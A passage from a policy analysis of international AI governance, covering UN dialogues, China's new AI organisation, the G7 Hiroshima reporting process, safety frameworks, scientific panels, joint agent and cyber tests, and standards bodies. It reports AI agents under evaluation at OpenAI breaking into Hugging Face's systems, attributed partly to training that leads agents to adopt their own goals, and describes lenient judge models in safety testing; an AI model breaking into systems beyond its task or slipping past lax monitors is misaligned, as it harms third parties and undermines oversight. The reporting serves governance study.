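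The main product of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance was a summary by its two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The summary records what the co-chairs heard and does not commit the governments that took part. The co-chairs reported four areas of emerging agreement. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first two are that AI holds promise if countries weigh it against the risks and build real capacity, and that unequal computing power, data and skills still determine who can develop and govern it. CADE's list of recurring themes also includes human rights and the protection of children, but not races between developers or warnings about incidents.

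In September 2025, before the Geneva meeting, Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". In February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI. China has argued since 2023 for a leading UN role, which would give developing countries more say than they have in the G7. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) interpreted that summer's meetings as a sign that the two countries were moving further apart. The Dialogue cannot control anyone, so their disagreement matters less for it than it would for a body with that power.

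The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The scientific panel's next annual report will inform the session.

### China's new organisation

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. No country had formally announced membership until 16 July 2026, when 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, as Reuters reported in *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* (The Straits Times). Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed it on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

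By 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to a foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). He said China was still working to make the organisation operational, with a focus on practical cooperation with developing countries. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026) gives 26 November 2026 as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian decree accepting it, so it is unclear whether the organisation legally existed by the end of that month.

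RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists the organisation's planned functions, which include harmonising technical standards, making AI systems from different countries work together and supporting open-source software. RCC is a regional communications body to which several of the founding members belong. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that the organisation is outside the UN system, though UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. At the conference that followed, he called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi Jinping proposed in 2023, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

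Only four of the World AI Cooperation Organization's first signatories (Brazil, China, Indonesia and Kenya) had also signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI summit, and none belongs to the G7. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* gives the full list, which fits Reuters' regional count. China is the only signatory with developers near the frontier, so the organisation could help many countries use and regulate AI but has no obvious way to ease a race between Chinese and American companies.

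### The Hiroshima Process as a routine

The G7 governments launched the Hiroshima Process in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. In October, two days before the Bletchley summit, they published a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. The actions include testing models throughout their life, reporting serious incidents, protecting systems from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

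The code gave outsiders no way to tell who was following it, so the G7 asked the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, to design a reporting system. The OECD tried out a questionnaire in 2024 and launched the final version in February 2025. Developers use it to describe how they identify and manage risks, secure their models, handle incidents, label AI-generated content and fund safety research. They are supposed to update their answers every year.

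The OECD publishes the answers on a website, where customers, regulators and rivals can read them. It does not check whether the answers are true, so the reports do little to reduce the detection lag. In September 2025, OECD analysts published a comparison of the first 20 reports, from organisations including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The G7 reporting process is the most regular of the government routines, and the easiest one in which to trace a decision towards practice. G7 leaders agreed on a code, officials turned it into questions, and companies answered them in public. The process is weakest after publication, because no rule requires anyone to read a report or respond to it. A company can describe what it already does, skip the next round and face no penalty. Better evidence that the process works would be a developer adopting a safeguard between its first and second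 reports after seeing it in a rival's answers, or a regulator questioning a company about something it had reported.

### Military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on military AI in February 2023. At the first, in The Hague, about 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call for responsible use. The second, in Seoul in September 2024, drew a similar number of endorsements, but China did not endorse it.

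At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final text. Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not. The text was non-binding, but fairly specific about human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command and testing. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, because they wanted limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did.

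The United States and China endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which asked little of them, about two weeks after declining to sign the text in A Coruña, which dealt more closely with their armed forces. The subjects differ, and governments guard their military freedom more closely than anything else, but George Downs and his colleagues would have predicted this contrast from their work on easy promises.

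### From a Seoul promise to a Californian law

The companies' promise at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks has had more follow-through than any other decision from these forums. Most of the signatories later published a framework. In September 2025 California, where several of the companies have their headquarters, adopted SB 53, which legally requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The law took effect in January 2026, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

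It is less clear how much of this the summit caused. Anthropic published its first such framework in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, so the Seoul summit adopted an existing practice. California's legislators could have copied it directly from the companies. The summit's contribution is easier to see among companies that had not already published frameworks. The South Korean company Naver published its framework within weeks of the summit, though it may have been preparing one anyway.

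SB 53 leaves out the most demanding part of the Seoul promise, that companies would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their limits. The law requires a developer to follow its own framework, but the developer sets the limits and may change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that fears falling behind a rival can therefore relax a limit without breaking the law. The public will at least learn of the change, which the Hiroshima reports do not guarantee.

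### The case against the forums and the case for them

Critics can point out that governments have affirmed at successive meetings that AI should be trustworthy, inclusive and safe, usually without saying what they would do differently in the near term. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) found that the week was stronger on investment than on binding commitments.

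Dilution is harder to separate from a change that many governments wanted, which was wider participation. Only 28 countries were at Bletchley, so most of the world had no say in a discussion of risks that would affect it. Inviting everyone brought in other legitimate concerns. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China. Countries without them have good reason to put access first. But a forum of 163 delegations has less time for the few governments and companies that could start or stop a race. Large meetings have other uses, but they are a poor place to negotiate safeguards between rival developers.

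In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026), Bradley McNeil argues that the UN also fails the countries it has brought in, because it warns about a few companies' power while promoting a rapid spread of AI that depends on those companies. A country might build its own data centres and still rely on Nvidia's chips, American cloud services and OpenAI's models. He makes the same objection to a proposed Global AI Fund, which could depend on contributions from the dominant firms. The argument is persuasive about dependence, but a country that waited for a fairer market might get neither AI systems nor the expertise to regulate them. McNeil acknowledges that the UN has no power to redistribute control over AI.

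The growing number of venues creates a different problem, forum shopping. The Carnegie Endowment's 2024 warning about it was partly a prediction, but China can now pursue technical standards through an organisation in Shanghai that has no G7 members. The G7's Hiroshima Process has its own code and reporting system. If the two produced incompatible tests, a developer might pass one and claim to be safe without taking the other. This has not happened yet, because the Shanghai organisation has not begun work. It may also concentrate on training and equipment for poorer countries, which the Hiroshima Process was not designed to supply. Duplication would become harmful if governments began sending their few specialists to several meetings on the same subject.

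Defenders reply that the communiqués are the forums' least important product. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a rare opportunity at a time when other avenues for cooperation are shrinking. The EU's statement there, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (EEAS, 2026), described it as the first dedicated meeting on AI governance for all UN members. Officials who know one another may find it easier to act quickly later. The meetings are also cheap. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* puts the cost of the Geneva summit at about CHF 6 million, so even a small contribution to preventing a serious accident would repay it.

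The best evidence for this defence is that the institutes Britain and the United States announced around the Bletchley summit have survived. Both governments later removed the word "safety" from their institute's name, and the United States changed president and refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, yet both institutes kept testing models. Their officials had built skills and working relationships with developers that were useful whatever the latest declaration said. The Bletchley summit was only part of why the institutes lasted, because Britain had set up the team that became its institute several months earlier, and both governments also had national security reasons to keep going.

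The World Internet Conference found a similar pattern in the 24 countries it assessed in 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Some of the clearest gaps were in emergency response, cross-border exchanges of risk information and cross-border exercises. After four summits, governments had made more progress in setting up offices than in giving them ways to check foreign developers or practise for an emergency together. The assessment may have missed confidential arrangements.

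## Joint scientific reports and joint model tests

The scientific panels and testing institutes that governments have set up since Bletchley do more technical work than the summits. The panels write shared assessments of what AI can do and how it might cause harm, and the institutes jointly test AI systems. In the models of AI races, credible evidence of danger can change what each competitor wants to do, whereas a promise of good behaviour cannot. But the evidence has to reach the people who decide on releases and rules, and they have to believe it.

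### How a shared assessment is made

A shared assessment usually draws on existing research instead of new experiments. Its writers choose questions, collect the research, write a draft, send it to reviewers and decide which objections to accept. Much depends on who gives final approval. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), officials from 195 countries approve the summary of each report line by line (Pouget, Dennis et al., *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024). A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it later. But the process takes five to seven years, and critics accuse the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

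AI advances too fast for that timetable. In its preliminary report, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cites a study in which the length of some software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that pace, the length would grow three- to eightfold in one year and more than a thousandfold in six.

The International AI Safety Report is quicker, with editions in January 2025 and February 2026. The governments at Bletchley asked for it, Britain commissioned it, and the UK's AI Security Institute hosts its secretariat, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report (2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the report. For the 2026 edition, more than 30 writers sent early drafts to subject specialists. They then sent a combined draft to senior researchers, civil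 society groups, companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and a panel of advisers nominated by governments. The advisers gave "technical feedback only" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and the writers used reviewers' comments where they thought appropriate.

Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one adviser for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to Bengio's abstract. The countries include China but not the United States.

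Governments have more influence over who sits on the UN panel. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 members after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The UN received more than 2,600 candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2 (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Ukraine abstained because it thought the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, including a bank, might be a conflict of interest. The panel may not cover military AI or prescribe policy.

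| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the people | Britain set the original procedures and gave the chair editorial control; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends members; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Who can change the text | The writing team; the chair has ultimate responsibility | The 40 members |
| What governments can do | Comment on a draft through their nominees | Hear updates and discuss the finished report |
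| How the text treats disagreement | A disclaimer that it may not represent every contributor's view; the 2024 interim edition also printed an Irish dissent | A disclaimer that it represents a "broad consensus" and that members need not endorse every point |

The Irish adviser had objected that the interim report's general tone was "excessively negative". Printing the objection showed readers who disagreed and why, without giving Ireland a veto.

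In 2024, Pouget and colleagues recommended that the UN run a slower, IPCC-like process in which governments help write a broad report, while a separate body of independent scientists assesses advanced AI every year. But the UN also chose independent scientists for its own assessment. As a result, there are two fairly quick assessments that governments didn't write, and no existing assessment obliges governments to accept its findings.

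The UN panel and the Safety Report also overlap. Bengio co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the report. Both bodies review much of the same research. Agreement between them is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent teams would be.

### Is the UN panel independent?

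On 8 July 2026, days after the panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues challenged it in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. They argued that outsiders had no way to check whether anyone had captured the panel, though they said they had no evidence that anyone had. Virginia Dignum had herself served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

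The first part of their complaint is about money and industry. The panel names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but it doesn't give the amounts or any conditions. Members must disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their term, but the founding resolution doesn't require the UN to publish these disclosures. Oweke writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The European Medicines Agency puts each expert's declaration of interests in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Either approach would be better than private disclosure with no known procedure for acting on it.

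Tucker and colleagues also ask whether governments can filter the text. The panel states that it "exercised full discretion" over the content and that each member has formally promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. UN staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on substance. This account makes IPCC-style editing by governments unlikely, though outsiders have only the panel's word for how the drafting worked in practice. Governments keep some indirect influence because the General Assembly appoints the members and may review the panel's terms of reference during its eighty-second session.

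The secretariat's position is more awkward because the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates it, has a policy agenda of its own. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that governments did not want to entrust the secretariat to that office alone. He adds that governments could not agree on the panel's working rules in advance, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules.

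In February, Britain urged the panel's new members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed. The preliminary report describes a three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings over about three months. Tucker and colleagues still could not find out how the panel settles disagreements or what counts as consensus.

This is their most serious point, because the panel's task includes documenting where scientists disagree. Its members differ in public, at least in emphasis. At a UN event in September, Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can plausibly extrapolate, on which experts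 still disagree. A government that dislikes a warning can suppose that half the panel doubted it, and nobody can correct that impression from a general disclaimer.

Tucker and colleagues also point out that the panel criticises developers for assessing their own systems, yet takes much of its evidence on capabilities from developers. This would be hard to avoid, since companies hold most of the current data. The panel could mark which findings depend on a developer's own tests, but it can't replace those tests, because independent evidence has to come from people who run models themselves.

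### The evaluation network

The evaluation network links government bodies that evaluate AI in Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reports that members met in San Diego in December 2025 and changed the network's name and mandate. They agreed to concentrate on methods for measuring what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses, and the United Kingdom became the coordinator. Governments that disagree about regulation can probably support a network focused on measurement more easily than one focused on safety. The drawback is that they can agree on how to measure a danger without agreeing on how much of it is acceptable.

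The network's first best-practice document, completed around its Seoul meeting in July 2026, has the same focus. It is mainly for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who work for neither the developer nor its customers. It gives advice on comparable settings and scoring, and also covers how to define the purpose of a test, keep useful logs and find common faults in the test software.

Three institutes wrote companion papers, which AISI summarises. Singapore's institute discusses how to test a whole AI system rather than only the model inside it. Canada's argues for openness about methods, except for details that would help someone build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack or get around a model's safeguards. France's advises institutes with limited resources to first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it.

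### The third joint test

The network ran its first joint test in November 2024. Its second, in February 2025, examined whether models that seem safe in English are also safe in other languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The third tested AI agents, and the network published the results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). Every current member of the network except the United States took part. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives the details.

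Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes gave two models about 1,500 tasks and about 1,200 software tools. They tested in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. France and Kenya added tasks and tools of their own. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's scoring of the English results, and six institutes translated the material into their own languages. Two other models then judged whether each agent had behaved safely, and people reviewed those judgments.

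The agents passed about 40% of the English tasks. The best pass rate in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but in some categories the language made no difference and in others English did worse. In an earlier joint test that used ordinary conversations, pass rates reached about 99%. This gap suggests that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots, but doesn't prove it, because the two tests used different models, topics and amounts of data.

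The judge models disagreed with the human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. Suppose that an agent passes 40% of its tasks and a judge is wrong about 23% of them. If the errors are split evenly between lenient and harsh, they cancel out, and the measured pass rate will be the correct 40% even though nearly a quarter of the tasks were misjudged. If all the errors are lenient, the measured pass rate will be 63%, and an institute that relied on automated judging could approve an unsafe agent.

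Britain led the other strand, on cyberattacks. Institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU ran two open models on two public sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and Intercode. They first agreed on common settings: ten attempts at each task, up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt, and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random a model's output is. The institutes then divided the settings among themselves and varied them.

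| Change to the set-up | What happened |
|---|---|
| Higher temperature | One model became less accurate; the other hardly changed |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | Almost no additional successes |
| One tool or one instruction changed | No significant effect on the overall success rate |

The results varied less than the network's warning about small methodological changes had suggested. But the strand used only two models and had limited statistical power, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. More capable models might also make better use of a larger token limit.

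Faults in the test software may have mattered more. The models ran into them on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. If a model failed 60 tasks out of 100 and ran into a fault on 40% of those, it might have passed up to 24 more had the software worked, scoring 64% instead of 40%. The faulty tasks could still be solved another way, so the real difference was probably smaller. Underestimating a model's hacking ability is dangerous because it makes the model look safer than it is.

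The first strand is the better argument for joint testing. Few institutes have staff who can judge an agent's behaviour in Kiswahili, Korean and French, and no single institute would have discovered how far the judges' leniency extended across languages. A well-funded institute could have run the cyber strand alone, but running it jointly showed that three teams could agree on common settings and divide the analysis, which they would need to do before relying on one another's results.

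### Effects on releases and rules

These reports and joint tests are hard to trace to any developer's release or any government's rule. The third test could hardly have affected a release, because the institutes concealed the models' names. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources explains in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) that the test's main purpose was to improve testing methods rather than rank models. By the standard in the French paper, the decision the test informed was how to run the next one.

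Test results can change how companies release models. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after pre-release tests of those models could not rule out that they would help novices make biological weapons. They also count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The first edition of their report appeared that year, but the companies' promises at Seoul are a more obvious cause.

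Governments have also intervened without waiting for a shared assessment. Tucker and colleagues describe how an American export-control order in June 2026 forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. They attribute both the order and its reversal to executive discretion.

The UN panel came closest to a political result in September 2026 with its first thematic brief, which followed a break-in by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) attributed the break-in to neglected cybersecurity and, more worryingly, to training methods that can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the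 panel concluded that making such a system more competent could strengthen the unwanted behaviour.

dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control on the day the brief came out. They had presumably agreed on their text beforehand, so the incident itself is more likely than the brief to have prompted the declaration. Still, the panel gave governments a common account of a serious accident in the same season that it happened. It did this quickly by publishing an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that the panel's briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

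### China outside the network

The UN panel reports that American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models. Because China is not in the network, the network lacks access to many of these developers. Its institutes can download and test Chinese models whose developers publish them openly, but only after release, when any harm may already have begun. Chinese regulators also have little reason to trust results from a group that includes an institute from China's main rival but none from China. If the American and Chinese governments ever agreed on a safety limit and the network found that a Chinese model had crossed it, the finding would look partisan to Beijing.

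China's absence lets the members discuss dangerous test material more freely than they could with a strategic rival present. Canada's paper shows that they already worry about how much to disclose.

American participation is patchy too. The United States belongs to the network but did not take part in the second or third joint test. It had no nominee on the advisory panel for the 2026 Safety Report. It voted against the UN panel's appointment, though two American and two Chinese scientists sit on that panel as individuals. Neither the 2026 Safety Report nor any of the three joint tests had the full participation of both the American and Chinese governments.

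The third test included Mandarin, although no Chinese institute took part. The language work may be the easiest place to change that. Checking whether an agent leaks a customer's details in Mandarin reveals little about how close either country is to its next advance. Going by the race models, that is the kind of information rivals should be most careful about sharing.

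## Standards bodies and professional associations

Chinese and American specialists work together on SC 42, the committee that writes international AI standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run it jointly. The American standards body provides the secretariat, and the committee first met in Beijing in April 2018. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government. One of the drafts concerns what information an AI incident report should contain.

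### From proposal to national vote

An ISO/IEC standard usually starts as a proposal from one country's standards body. Members of the relevant committee vote on whether to take it up, and several of them must also promise to send experts. A working group of these experts writes a draft. They take part as individuals, though their employers generally pay for their time. National bodies comment on the draft, and the group answers the comments and revises the text, sometimes more than once.

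The committee then looks for consensus, which under ISO's rules means that no important interest keeps up its opposition on a substantial point, even if some members still disagree. National bodies next have 12 weeks to vote, and each country has one vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all the votes cast are against. If 40 countries vote, 11 can block the draft, but neither China nor the United States can block it alone. If the comments led to technical changes, a second vote of eight weeks follows.

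### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 completed in December 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess the risks of its systems and their effects on people, check whether its precautions work, and correct those that don't. An annex lists 38 controls, such as keeping logs and recording where data came from. An organisation may leave out a control if it explains why.

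A company seeking certification hires an audit firm, because ISO does not issue certificates. The auditors read the company's documents, interview staff and sample records to see whether the company follows its own procedures. They return every year and repeat the full audit after three years.

Auditors for ISO/IEC 42001 do not test whether a model would help someone carry out a cyberattack, and the standard sets no level of danger at which a company must hold back a release. The company also chooses which parts of its business to have certified. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. A rival willing to accept far more risk could get the same certificate by writing down its limits and keeping to them, so certification is a weak sign of caution.

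### How a voluntary text gains force

ISO standards are voluntary, but customers can require certification in contracts, and governments can require it of their suppliers. World Trade Organization rules also require members to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist.

The EU gives some standards a more direct legal effect. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, which Euronews (2025) describes as made up of 34 national standards bodies, to write a "harmonised standard" in support of a law. The Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the part of the law that the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must show that its method is good enough.

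International standards do not automatically qualify for use under the EU's AI Act. In February 2026 the European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's quality management duties. One reason was that ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A company that insured itself against lawsuits would reduce its risk in ISO's sense without making its customers safer.

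### Late standards and postponed duties

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. It has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). In May 2023 the European Commission asked for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Adopting existing standards was easier than writing new ones. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) counted 11 published documents, most of them taken from ISO/IEC.

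CEN and CENELEC missed the August 2025 deadline for the standards written specifically for the AI Act. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation went well. The law firm CMS reported that several members of JTC 21 warned this could undermine consensus.

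By July 2026 the committee had finished EN 18286, on quality management, but the standards on risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity were still drafts. The Commission announced on 19 October that it had cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that this was the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* reports that several others may not be ready until April 2027.

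The EU postponed the duties that the standards were meant to explain. Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in products such as medical devices moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the amending law lists late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities among its reasons. The new dates are fixed, so further delay in JTC 21 would not postpone the duties again. This removes any incentive companies might have had to slow the committee's work, although there is no evidence that anyone did so on purpose.

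AI developers work to a much shorter timetable, as a comparison with one company's releases shows.

| Standard | Start of work | Publication | Some OpenAI releases in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2020 | December 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 |
| EN 18286 | May 2023, counting from the Commission's request | By July 2026 | GPT-4o, o1, o3, GPT-5 |

OpenAI had released all four models in the last row before EN 18286 reached public consultation. The delay matters less for a management standard than for a test method. A rule about who must approve a release can still apply after several generations of models, while a test designed for chatbots may not cover what an AI agent does.

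### Company employees on the committees

*Bias baked in* (2025), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 people who said online that they took part in JTC 21. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%, and only 13 came from civil society. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries express very similar views in a meeting and later discovering that they all had the same line manager.

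The Commission accepted in January 2025 that industry had a majority on JTC 21. A year later it cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. Neither claim is conclusive. If the committee had 300 members, and the campaigners classified their 143 correctly, the industry share could be anywhere from 26% to 78%. The questionnaire's "independents" may also include consultants with corporate clients. CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of members with their employers, so outsiders cannot check the committee's makeup.

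In its defence, the Commission says that companies have technical knowledge the work needs and are the main users of the finished standards. It can refuse to cite a poor standard, and the European Parliament and member states can object to one. An organisation representing small businesses leads the group responsible for risk and quality management.

This is a good answer for questions such as how to keep a log, but it is less convincing when a committee has to decide how much bias is acceptable. *Standardised bias* describes the dilemma: standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle such questions themselves, but people with opposed interests may be unable to agree.

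Money also affects who can keep taking part. ETUC (2026) complained that only professional standards writers can afford to participate. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year, which has to cover standards work on every subject. Kerry and colleagues want wider access for poorer countries too. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to be more open about how EU AI standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

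Company influence probably makes standards easier to meet. A participant told the campaigners that drafting often begins with an empty page and a call for contributions, so a company that already has an internal policy can offer that policy as a first draft. The resulting standard will require little of the company beyond what it already does, much as George Downs and his colleagues argued about treaties. It could still improve practices at smaller companies that had no policy.

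### The EU code of practice

The AI Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, before any harmonised standard covered them. The Act provided for a code of practice as a stopgap. Thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society could comment. The work ran from September 2024 to 10 July 2025, finishing two months late but taking far less time than either standard in the table. The experts could decide between conflicting comments themselves, whereas a standards committee has to win over its opponents.

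The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to the most capable models. A developer that signs this chapter promises to write a safety framework, test its models for severe risks, and report serious incidents to the authorities within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It must also divide responsibility for risk among its staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes those who oversee risks, those who own them, those who support and monitor their management, and those who provide assurance. More than a year after the first companies signed, the paper still found that this part of the code needed clarification.

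The first list of signatories, in August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the list.

Signing the code changes how a developer can show that it meets its legal duties, but not the duties themselves. The AI Act binds Meta, which hasn't signed, as much as OpenAI, which has. The Commission checks mainly whether a signatory follows the code, while a company that hasn't signed must explain its own methods and can expect more questions. Following the code does not create the presumption of conformity that comes with following a harmonised standard.

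Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine them whether or not they sign the code, so staying out offers less of an advantage than in the race model by Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, where developers that refused to pledge escaped punishment. The code is therefore a poor test of what a purely voluntary promise can achieve.

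### American work on AI agents

The US institute in the evaluation network is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three lines of work: helping industry develop standards and the United States lead in international bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity. Identity matters for misuse because a bank that receives instructions from an agent needs to know whose agent it is.

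NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* also lists "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier" as an aim. A good method of identifying agents would be useful in any country, whatever the motive for developing it, but a Chinese committee has little reason to adopt a standard that China's main rival presents as a means to dominance. If the two countries used incompatible systems, fraudsters could exploit the gaps between them.

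The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects such standards to influence government purchasing and supervision, and has advised financial institutions to get involved early. NIST was still collecting comments on agent security in March 2026 and on agent identity in April, more than a year after developers began selling agents.

### Whether certified companies behave differently

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for good studies of its effects, but researchers have spent decades studying ISO 9001, on quality management, and ISO 14001, on environmental management, which also rely on procedures and audits.

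Some of the results are encouraging. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash examined about 3,000 American industrial sites and found that those certified under ISO 14001 reduced their pollution more than the others, even after accounting for each site's earlier emissions and legal compliance. David Levine and Michael Toffel's *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010) compared nearly 1,000 companies in California, some that adopted ISO 9001 and similar ones that did not. The adopters were more likely to survive and grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not. Both studies tried to correct for selection bias, though neither could assign certificates at random.

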